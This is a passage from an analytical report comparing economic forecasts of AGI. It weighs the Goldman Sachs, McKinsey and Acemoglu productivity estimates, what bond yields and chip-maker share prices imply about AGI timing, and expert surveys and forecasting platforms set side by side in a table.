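Yee and colleagues also estimate that automation could generate $2.9 trillion of economic value a year in America by 2030. For each occupation, they multiply employment by wages and by the share of work that firms automate in the midpoint scenario. The result is the pay for the hours machines would take over. How much of it turns into extra output depends on what people do with the freed time, which they leave out of their analysis.

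The $2.9 trillion figure implies very fast adoption. The pay they report for different groups of occupations averages about $68,000 a year, so roughly 155 million employees earn about $10.5 trillion. To reach $2.9 trillion, machines would have to take over more than a quarter of America's paid work, measured by wages, within about five years. The same authors say adoption may take decades, noting that electricity needed more than thirty years to spread. A client who plans around their figure is relying on AI to spread much faster than that.

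### Goldman Sachs and the difficulty cut-off

Goldman Sachs's estimate relies on fewer separate judgements, so the effect of each is easier to see. In a March 2023 note, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues used O*NET, an American database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations. O*NET sorts work into 39 kinds of activity and rates the difficulty of tasks on a seven-point scale. The economists judged that AI could help automate 13 of these kinds and assumed that it could do tasks up to level 4. They excluded occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical work.

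They then averaged the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to important and complex ones, and averaged the occupations, weighting each by its employment. AI could do a quarter of American work on this measure, including 46 per cent of office and administrative work, 44 per cent of legal work and 6 per cent of construction. The worldwide figure is lower, at 18 per cent, partly because the economists assumed that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies.

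A simplified example shows what the cut-off does. Suppose a legal assistant works 40 hours a week. She spends 8 hours on scheduling at level 3, 6 hours summarising documents at level 4 and 4 hours drafting contracts at level 5. The other 22 hours go on activities outside the thirteen. With the cut-off at level 4, AI can do 14 of her 40 hours, or 35 per cent. If she uses all the time she saves for equally productive work, her output rises by

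1 ÷ (1 − 0.35) − 1 ≈ 54 per cent.

If the cut-off is level 3, AI can do 20 per cent of her work and her output rises by 25 per cent. If it is level 5, AI can do 45 per cent of her work and her output rises by 82 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 6 or 7 changes neither figure, because she has no harder tasks among the thirteen activities.

The same thing happens in Goldman's estimate for the whole economy. Less powerful AI reduces the exposed share of work considerably, but AI "much more powerful" than in the base case raises it only from 25 to 27 per cent, because by then AI can do nearly all the work in the thirteen activities the economists selected. An AGI could presumably do the other nonphysical activities too, but the estimate would still put the exposed share at about 27 per cent. Because it counts only the selected activities, the estimate cannot represent AGI, however high the cut-off.

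The economists estimate that AI would raise growth in American labour productivity (output per hour worked) by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They expect most exposed workers to keep their jobs and use some of the time saved productively, and they assume that displaced workers will find other jobs. For illustration, they assume that AI replaces workers in jobs where it can do at least half of the work, which account for 7 per cent of employment. It helps another 63 per cent of workers and has little effect on the remaining 30 per cent.

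Productivity had grown by only 1.3 per cent a year in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*, so an extra 1.5 points a year would more than double growth. Over ten years, the extra growth adds up to about 16 per cent. By the formula above, AI would have to save about 14 per cent of all work to produce that gain, or a little over half of the quarter that is exposed. The last column of the table applies the same proportion to Goldman's other scenarios as a rough way to show the effect of the cut-off. These figures are not the bank's own forecasts.

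| Goldman Sachs scenario | Share of American work exposed | Extra productivity growth a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI | 14% | 0.8 points |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 20% | 1.2 points |
| Base case | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 26% | 1.6 points |
| Much more powerful AI | 27% | 1.6 points |
| AI combined with robots for physical tasks | 35% | 2.2 points |

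### Seven per cent of world output, starting when?

The note's most quoted figure is that AI could eventually raise world output by 7 per cent. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, the bank's public summary, puts this at almost $7 trillion. The same sentence mentions the 1.5 points of productivity growth, which are for the United States but are easy to read as part of the same forecast. The National's *AI may affect 300 million jobs but will boost global economy* (2023) reports a separate estimate of 1.4 points a year for the world, which would come to about 15 per cent over ten years, twice the headline figure. Goldman expects emerging economies to benefit later, which may explain some of the difference.

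According to The National, the ten years begin once at least half of the world's companies use AI, not in 2023. If that happens in 2028, the gains arrive by 2038. Dating the gains therefore requires a forecast of adoption. A company with a few chatbot subscriptions might also count as using AI, although it would automate very little of its work.

The bank later supplied dates. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani expect AI to start measurably affecting American output in 2027. They estimate that by 2034 it will add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in the United States, an average of 0.3 in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones. They still start from the finding that AI could automate about a quarter of work in advanced economies. The 0.4 points allow for slow adoption, while the earlier 1.5 points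 describe the decade after adoption is already widespread, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the bank has become much more pessimistic.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7 per cent gain over ten years, which Santander quotes, comes from a similar formula. Goldman Sachs (2024) presented his view of AI alongside those of its own analysts, including Briggs, who remained more optimistic. Acemoglu measures total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour:

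productivity gain = share of work that AI affects × average cost saving on that work.

The formula follows from a standard result in economics. If a business spends 5 per cent of its budget on a task and the task becomes 15 per cent cheaper, its total costs fall by 0.75 per cent. The same holds for a whole economy, as long as the change is small.

Round numbers close to Acemoglu's own show why his result is so low. About a fifth of work is exposed to AI, not far below Goldman's quarter. But he counts only the tasks that firms will find profitable to automate within ten years, which are roughly a quarter of the exposed ones, or 5 per cent of all work. AI cuts the cost of this work by about 15 per cent, so productivity rises by 0.75 per cent.

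Goldman's 16 per cent is about 21 times as large as Acemoglu's estimate. A factor of five comes from the share of work counted, because Goldman starts from 25 per cent and Acemoglu ends up with 5 per cent. The remaining factor of a little over four comes from the gain per task, partly because Goldman measures labour productivity and Acemoglu measures total factor productivity. When total factor productivity rises, firms usually invest more as well, which raises labour productivity further. If labour receives 60 per cent of national income, Acemoglu's gain would eventually raise labour productivity by about 1.25 per cent, and Goldman's figure would be about 13 times as large.

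Acemoglu and Goldman disagree only slightly about what AI can do. They disagree more about how much of that work firms will find worth automating within a decade, and about how much each automated task saves. Acemoglu also counts ten years from now, while Goldman counts ten years from widespread adoption, so if adoption is slow, both estimates could be roughly right for different decades.

Acemoglu's saving per task looks like the weaker input in 2026. He took it from early experiments in which workers used chatbots for writing and customer service, and he expected smaller savings on harder tasks. AI systems can now complete software tasks that take an expert many hours, so the early experiments probably understate what firms could save on some work. His caution about profitability is harder to dismiss, because a system can be good enough to do a task and still cost too much once a firm has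 paid to install it, check its output and reorganise the work around it.

### What changes as AI approaches AGI

Task models start from a list of today's work, so they leave out new kinds of work that people invent. This is a reasonable simplification for a technology that changes a quarter of today's work. Hatzius and colleagues note that new occupations account for most long-run employment growth, and on that basis they expect displaced workers to find jobs. McKinsey's growth estimates depend on workers moving to activities at least as productive as their old ones.

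AGI would undermine that assumption. A machine that can do most cognitive work could probably do most new cognitive work too, so an accountant who lost her job might find that AI already did the job she retrained for. Output could still grow quickly, because the machines would be producing it, but output per worker would no longer be much of a guide to what workers earned. Some new jobs might survive because customers prefer a person, though nobody knows how many.

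Goldman and Acemoglu also leave out AI's effect on research. They estimate how much more the economy can produce once AI takes over certain tasks. Once firms have adopted AI, that gain is complete and growth returns to its old rate. But Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) argue in *Machines of mind* that AI also speeds up innovation, which would raise growth for as long as the faster innovation lasted.

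A forecast that stops after ten years can easily miss the gains from faster research. Suppose AI raises productivity in one economy by 16 per cent over a decade and then has no further effect. In a second economy, it speeds up research enough to permanently raise annual growth from 1.3 to 2.3 per cent. After ten years the second economy has gained only about 10 per cent from AI, but it overtakes the first after about fifteen years, and after thirty its gain is about 34 per cent. If AI could do all of the research, it might add much more than one point to growth, although experiments and chip factories would still limit the increase.

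Bottlenecks work in the opposite direction. Suppose that making anything requires every kind of task in fixed proportions, and that machines do their share instantly and for nothing. If everyone moves to the tasks that remain, output can rise at most to

1 ÷ (share of work left to people)

times its old level. Automating the 57 per cent of American hours in McKinsey's late scenario would raise output at most 2.3-fold. At 90 per cent the limit is tenfold, and at 99 per cent it is a hundredfold. The step from 90 to 99 per cent therefore matters far more than the step from zero to 57, but a model of today's technology provides almost no evidence about it.

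By the same formula, an AGI confined to computers might have a smaller economic effect than people expect. According to Yee and colleagues, 35 per cent of American working hours require physical capabilities. If AI did everything else and robots did not improve, output could not triple. Firms can avoid some physical work, for example by replacing shop visits with online services, so the true ceiling would be higher. But construction, care and repairs would take up a growing share of human work, and their prices would rise relative to the prices of everything machines could do.

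Radiology is a small example of this kind of bottleneck. Radiologists' employment in America grew by about 3 per cent a year between 2017 and 2024, even though AI got better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic has deployed hundreds of AI models for analysing images and has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016. Yee and colleagues explain that AI freed doctors to concentrate on complex decisions and patient care. This is good evidence against assuming that jobs exposed to AI disappear, but weaker evidence about AGI, which could presumably make the complex decisions too.

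### Scenarios with growth rates attached

Because so many inputs are uncertain, forecasters often publish several economic scenarios. McKinsey estimates that automation of all kinds could add 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to world productivity growth from 2023 to 2040, including 0.1 to 0.6 points from generative AI. Over seventeen years, the low figure would raise productivity 9 per cent above what it would otherwise have been, and the high figure 77 per cent. These outcomes would call for very different budgets, and without probabilities a finance ministry has to decide for itself which to prepare for.

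In November 2025 Deutsche Bank set out balanced, boom and bust cases for AI. Labels like these help clients to test a portfolio, but they can also suggest that the balanced case is the likeliest simply because it is in the middle. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy grows by 2 per cent a year in a balanced case, 4 per cent in a boom and not at all in a bust. With probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, expected growth is

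0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.2 per cent.

Swapping the probabilities of the boom and the bust lowers expected growth to 1.8 per cent. Two clients who assign different probabilities to the same three cases could therefore disagree about whether AI will raise growth above 2 per cent.

Vanguard, an American fund manager, attaches probabilities to its scenarios for AI and the economy, so a client can compare them with other forecasts or ask what has changed when Vanguard revises them. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probabilities were good, because an event with a 30 per cent chance happens fairly often.

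Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas included much more extreme paths in a 2025 article on AI and living standards. Two of them show a singularity, a point at which machines that improve themselves make growth accelerate without limit. In one, output per person soars. In the other, humanity dies out and output falls to zero. The article draws these paths beside ordinary growth, which shows how narrow a range of outcomes the usual forecasts cover.

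Averaging such paths is not useful if output becomes infinite in one of them, because even a one-in-a-million chance of that path makes expected output infinite. A median avoids this problem. With a 1 per cent chance of limitless growth and a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the median path is still close to ordinary growth, even though a 1 per cent chance of extinction matters a great deal. A central growth forecast can therefore be sensible and still leave out the outcomes that people most want to know about.

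In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research instead published a scenario set in 2028. In it, AI works so well that companies lay off large numbers of office workers, who then spend less, which hurts the rest of the economy. Citrini gave the scenario no probability. The chain of events is the useful part, because a reader can check each step, such as how quickly firms could cut staff or whether falling prices would make up for lost wages. The date is much less useful, since the scenario would work much the same way if it were set in 2032.

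A scenario like this can still give investors a reason to sell. Suppose a share would lose 40 per cent of its value if the scenario came true, and investors raise the scenario's probability from 5 to 10 per cent after reading about it. The share should fall by about 2 per cent. A much larger fall would mean that investors had revised their views by more than that, were also worried about something else, or were selling because they expected others to sell.

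## What interest rates and share prices say about timing

The prices investors pay reflect what they expect. Investors who buy a thirty-year government bond lose money if they misjudge the next thirty years. If AGI were about to transform the economy, bond prices should start to move long before it arrived. Some economists have tried to use this reasoning to check the forecasts that laboratories and banks publish.

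### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the argument in a forum post in January 2023 and developed it into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They count AI as transformative if it makes world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year or causes human extinction. Both prospects give people less reason to save. People who expect to be ten times richer in ten years would rather spend now, when they have less money, and savings are no use to people who expect to be dead by then. If people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise.

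The argument rests on a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

The real interest rate, r, is the yearly rate after inflation, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person over the same period. ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, because they are impatient and because they may not live to see it. θ (theta) measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time. If θ is high, an extra dollar is worth much less to people once they are rich, so they will save only at a higher interest rate.

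With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. But economists disagree about θ. Chow and colleagues describe values from 0.5 to 5 as usual, which would put the rate under 30 per cent growth between 16 and 151 per cent.

Extinction risk affects the rate through ρ, but much less strongly. A 10 per cent chance of extinction, spread evenly over thirty years, adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the annual rate.

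### What a small chance of AGI does to a bond

Suppose a bond pays $100 in thirty years and nothing before then. If interest rates stay at 2 per cent, it is worth

100 ÷ 1.02³⁰ ≈ $55.21

today. If AGI arrives and rates jump to 10 per cent from year ten, it is worth only

100 ÷ (1.02¹⁰ × 1.10²⁰) ≈ $12.19.

An investor who sees a 20 per cent chance of the jump, and wants no extra reward for the risk, will pay the average of the two prices, weighted by their probabilities:

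0.8 × $55.21 + 0.2 × $12.19 ≈ $46.60.

At that price the bond yields about 2.6 per cent a year. The table gives the yield for other probabilities and for a jump that comes ten years later.

| Chance that rates jump to 10% | Yield if the jump comes in year ten | Yield if the jump comes in year twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
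| 50% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 7.3% | 4.6% |

A small probability of AGI barely moves the bond's yield, because most of the bond's price comes from the scenario in which AGI does not arrive. A more extreme AGI scenario changes little, since the bond's value cannot fall below zero. Even if rates jumped to 31 per cent instead of 10, a 20 per cent chance of the jump would raise the yield only to about 2.8 per cent.

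An analyst also cannot work out the date of a jump in interest rates from a single bond yield. A 20 per cent chance of a jump in year ten and a 29 per cent chance of the same jump in year twenty produce the same thirty-year yield. To distinguish them, the analyst would have to compare bonds of different maturities. A twenty-year bond would yield about 2.6 per cent in the first case but only 2 per cent in the second, because it would mature before rates rose.

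### The evidence across countries

In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues noted that America's thirty-year real interest rate had ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. They also thought markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years.

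The bond example supports a weaker conclusion, that investors weren't certain of a jump in year ten. If they had been, they would have demanded a yield above 7 per cent. But a 20 per cent chance of the jump would have added only 0.6 points to the yield. The same real rate had been below zero as recently as March 2022, and ordinary events had moved it by more than 1.6 points in nine months, so nobody could have identified a 0.6-point rise due to AGI.

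The argument also depends on interest rates following expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues tested this by comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields are close to real interest rates. Most earlier research had instead estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which works badly when inflation is changing fast. Where forecasters expected one more percentage point of growth, real rates were about 0.6 points higher.

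For a larger sample of 89 countries, most without such bonds, they subtracted inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, and the effect shrank to about 0.2 points. Expected growth explained up to 27 per cent of the variation in real rates in the first sample but only about 1 per cent in the second. The link exists, but other influences on interest rates are much larger. The paper's reply is that growth of 30 per cent would outweigh those influences. It probably would if investors were sure of such growth, but not if they saw only a modest chance of it.

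### How bonds react to new AI models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US bond yields around the release of major AI models. The first version of the paper covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and December 2025, and includes models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a new model makes investors expect much faster growth, or extinction, the Ramsey rule implies that real yields should rise.

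Bond yields fell instead, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower inflation expectations cannot fully explain the change. The falls tended to begin in the two or three weeks before a release, possibly because outside testers already had the model. An MIT Sloan article on the paper's first version wrongly reported that bond prices fell. A bond's price rises when its yield falls.

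Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields moved around 5,000 sets of random dates. Over fifteen trading days either side of a release, chance would produce movements as large as the real ones about 4 per cent of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With thirty days either side, the figure was 13 per cent, too high to rule out luck by the usual standard.

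They then used the Metaculus question that ARK Invest uses to separate good news from bad. The median date for AGI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group, and with the shorter window such a result would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The changes around the second group were small enough to be chance. This is the best evidence that bond investors were reacting to AI, because the effects of unrelated news would probably not match Metaculus forecasters' views of each model.

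The sample is still small. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so with the longer window every trading day of that year is close to at least one release. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which was a much bigger event for bond investors. The result stays statistically significant at some horizons when any single date is removed, but removing certain sets of two or three dates makes it insignificant.

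Daniel Björkegren extended the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). He found that yields fall after the release of closed models, which only their developers can run or license, but rise after the release of open ones, which anyone can download. A study that pools the two could therefore find little effect even if investors reacted strongly to both.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

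In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields through growth, the average AI model release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. It would be very odd if a series of impressive AI models had made investors that pessimistic about growth.

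Reduced fear of extinction cannot explain everything either. If humanity went extinct, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond with the same maturity date would both be worthless, so a change in the chance of extinction should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change around the time of releases for bonds of about nine years or longer, although the evidence is only moderately strong.

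The distribution of the gains offers a better explanation. Suppose AI makes shareholders rich while an office worker expects his consumption to shrink by 1 per cent a year. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, the Ramsey rule implies an interest rate of zero for him. He wants to save for hard times, and if savers like him set the price of safe bonds, yields fall even as the economy booms. In a model of this kind built by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

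Chow and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a newly rich elite that wanted to spend would push rates up on its own. This argument holds only if the elite does spend more. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the wealthy save a larger share of their gains, which lowers rates. Maresca himself had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where interest rates rise as households race to build up wealth before AI arrives. Economists evidently don't yet agree on whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates.

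Some kinds of growth can also give people a reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people expect AI to produce a treatment in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years to their lives, they have a strong reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep money valuable however rich people become. In that case, expected growth would not raise interest rates, but expected extinction still would.

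Uncertainty has a similar effect, because people who cannot tell whether AI will enrich or ruin them may save more as a precaution. The paper's version of the formula that allows for this lowers the interest rate by half of θ² times the variance of growth. If θ is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate is 2 percentage points lower.

### The rise in yields in 2026

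In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By August America's thirty-year real yield had reached about 3 per cent, close to an eighteen-year high (Reuters, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026).

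The Ramsey rule is not precise enough to show whether the rise in the real yield from 1.6 to 3 per cent means that investors had begun to expect AGI. On the 2023 argument, it might. By the method of the bond example, the rise corresponds to a chance of about 42 per cent that rates jump to 10 per cent in year ten. But under the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, a real rate of 3 per cent implies growth of 2 per cent a year, which is ordinary.

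The rise has several other possible explanations. Investors told Reuters that technology companies and governments were selling so many bonds that buyers wanted higher returns to take more. A Barclays analyst added that central banks had stopped buying. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues from data on American saving and investment that the budget deficit is the main cause.

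Borrowing for AI makes it especially hard to infer expectations of AGI from bond yields. It raises real yields on long bonds, just as those expectations are supposed to, whether or not the data centres ever produce an AGI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that technology companies' bonds had the same effect as increasing the supply of long-term government debt by more than 10 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*.

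George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank said in October 2026 that clients now named AI companies' borrowing as an important cause of rising yields, according to Wallstreetcn. A year earlier, they had told him that AI would hold down inflation and that the US Treasury would not let bonds slump. iProUP's *Deutsche Bank alerta que la IA será el mayor riesgo sistémico* presents the borrowing explanation as the bank's own finding, but in Wallstreetcn's fuller account Saravelos is reporting his clients' view and thinks it has gone too far. He expects that a safety incident, a failed stock-market listing or disappointing revenue at an AI company would help bonds. Such a recovery would not show whether borrowing or hopes for growth had pushed yields up, because a setback would reduce both.

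Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. They attribute roughly 70 per cent of that fifth to expectations of higher productivity and growth, and about 25 per cent to AI companies' debt. On these figures, those expectations account for about 14 per cent of the total rise. If the same share applied to the whole increase in the real yield since 2022, they would have added about 0.2 percentage points, and the implied chance of the jump to 10 per cent would drop from 42 per cent to about 7 per cent. ING's estimate also concerns productivity gains in general, which investors can expect without believing in AGI.

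ING's split is hard to reconcile with the event study. If hopes for AI-driven growth were pushing yields up, yields should rise when a new model exceeds expectations, but through 2025 they fell. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* also finds that investors lowered their long-run interest rate expectations around large releases. Investors may have changed their minds in 2026, but nobody has published an event study of that year's releases. Until someone does, debt and deficits look like the safer explanation for most of the rise in yields.

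### Why investors might not correct the price

Even if investors as a group underestimated AGI, those who knew better might not be able to move prices. Chow and colleagues estimated that such a mistake would leave $1 trillion of potential profit in the US government bond market alone. To collect some of it, a fund manager would have to borrow thirty-year bonds, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price once yields had risen.

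In the bond example, a rise in the yield from 2 to 2.6 per cent would earn her about 16 per cent of the sum she had bet. But if a recession first pushed the yield down to 1 per cent, the bond's price would rise from $55.21 to $74.19 and she would be down 34 per cent. Her clients might well withdraw their money before AGI arrived. Few investors can hold a losing position for ten years, and those who can, such as pension funds, usually need to own long bonds to match the pensions they have promised.

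The bet also pays best in a world where everyone is rich and a further million dollars matters little, and nobody can collect after an extinction. Defenders of the market signal can answer that an investor could profit before AGI arrives, once other investors change their minds, but she would then have to predict their opinions as well as the technology. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening*, published in September 2026 after the head of Anthropic had called for slower AI development, told bond investors to worry about inflation and government debt first. If most of them think this way, bond prices could fail to reflect AGI for years without anyone being able to profit from the error.

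### What chip makers' shares are worth

People cite the share prices of chip makers such as Nvidia more often than bond yields as a sign that AGI is near, but share prices are harder to interpret. A share is worth the profits that its owners expect, discounted at an interest rate that allows for time and risk. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a share is worth $100 if the company earns $10 a share every year for ever, or if it earns about $20.50 a share every year for seven years and then nothing. A high share price can therefore mean that investors expect a lasting transformation, or only that they expect the data-centre boom to continue until 2033.

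AGI could even lower the price. Suppose a company will earn $10 a share next year, its profits grow by 5 per cent a year and investors discount them at 9 per cent. The share is worth

$10 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = $250.

If the prospect of AGI raises profit growth to 8 per cent and the discount rate to 12 per cent, the price remains $250. If the discount rate rises to 14 per cent instead, the price falls to about $167. Chow and colleagues point out that the net effect on share prices depends on θ, which economists disagree about.

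Share prices are also an uncertain guide to when investors expect AGI. Shares would be worthless after human extinction, so fear of extinction lowers their prices, while hope of an economic boom raises them. A government might seize the profits of a company that built an AGI, or the company might have promised to give them away. AGI might also be built by an unlisted company, such as OpenAI, whose success need not raise the value of listed companies.

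A chip maker sells to most AI developers, so its shares should respond to good news about any of them. Andrews and Farboodi checked this with Nvidia. Its share price moved around model releases much as it did around random dates, except for brief periods well before the releases. This was true even for the models that led Metaculus forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

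## How the forecasts compare with expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Bond yields and share prices are a poor guide to when investors expect AGI, but several organisations have asked people for a date. The answers range from 2027 to the 2090s. Much of that range comes from how the question is worded, because people give very different dates for milestones that sound alike. Forecasters who mean nearly the same thing by AGI can still disagree by decades.

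### Who answers, and what they answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. According to its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people responded in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the invitations for this survey went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in one leading journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

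Nobody knows whether the other 90 per cent would have given similar dates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. AI Impacts accepts that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Those researchers know the newest systems best but also have the strongest financial interest in early dates.

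The published medians depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 80, 50 and 5 per cent, the middle researcher's median is 2045, but the average probability is 45 per cent, so an analyst who averages the curves will report a date later than 2045.

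The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions). Many panelists answer repeatedly, so a change in the median is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts would therefore make the median more stable but would not reduce each expert's uncertainty about the date.

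The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will exist. This avoids the need for a neutral judge, but it adds the time needed to convince a majority.

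A footnote to the same post defines AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. An analyst who copied that definition would misstate what the panel forecast.

Summaries can mislead in other ways. When the institute published the panel's views on whether AI would overtake superforecasters at forecasting, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for those views and that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer.

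Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's medians respond to news much faster than a survey does. The site has two long-running AGI questions. ARK Invest uses the stricter one, whose requirements include assembling a model car. The question on "weakly general" AI has no robotics task and requires a simpler Turing test, tests of language and school mathematics, and skill at an old video game. Forecasters may wait years to find out whether they were right, so they have less reason to be careful than with a question that closes next month.

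The AI Futures Project is a small group that forecasts with its own model and then adjusts the result by judgement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's six authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work, before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

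Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a much smaller poll of 103 researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. It defines AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast in its latest available version as of December 2026, with the bank and consultancy dates at the bottom.

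| Forecast | Type | What has to happen | Date | Probability | Respondents | Asked or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Model and judgement | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65%, without a deliberate slowdown | 6 authors | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Platform | One system passes four tests, none physical | August 2028 | 50% | About 1,800 | July 2026 |
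| Cybernews (Playtech) | Survey | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks | Within 3–5 years | Middle answer | 103 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Platform | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 | 50% | About 1,900 | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks (Portfolio) | Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 50% | 1,580 in whole survey | December 2024 |
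| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047 | 50%, if before 2100 | At least 264 with the experts | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel | The same | 2050 | 50%, if before 2100 | At least 264 with the superforecasters | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations (Portfolio) | Survey | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | 50% | 1,580 in whole survey | December 2024 |
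| Morgan Stanley | Computing power | A transformative leap, not defined | First half of 2026 | None given | None | March 2026 |
| Citrini Research | Scenario | AI causes mass layoffs of office workers | 2028 | None given | None | February 2026 |
| Deutsche Bank | Scenario with a borrowed date | Superintelligence | About 2030 | None given; not the base case | None | October 2026 |
| ARK Invest | Borrowed from Metaculus | The stricter Metaculus question | About the start of 2032, or earlier | Adjusted forecast | Metaculus users | January 2024 |
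| McKinsey | Automatable tasks | Machines take over half of working time | 2045 (range 2030–2060) | None given | Experts, number not given | June 2023 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look earlier than they are because they leave out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. The median expert gives it an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, there is a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

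0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent.

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. Even so, a client who compares the panel's 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042 will underestimate the difference by seven or eight years.

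### How wording changes the answer

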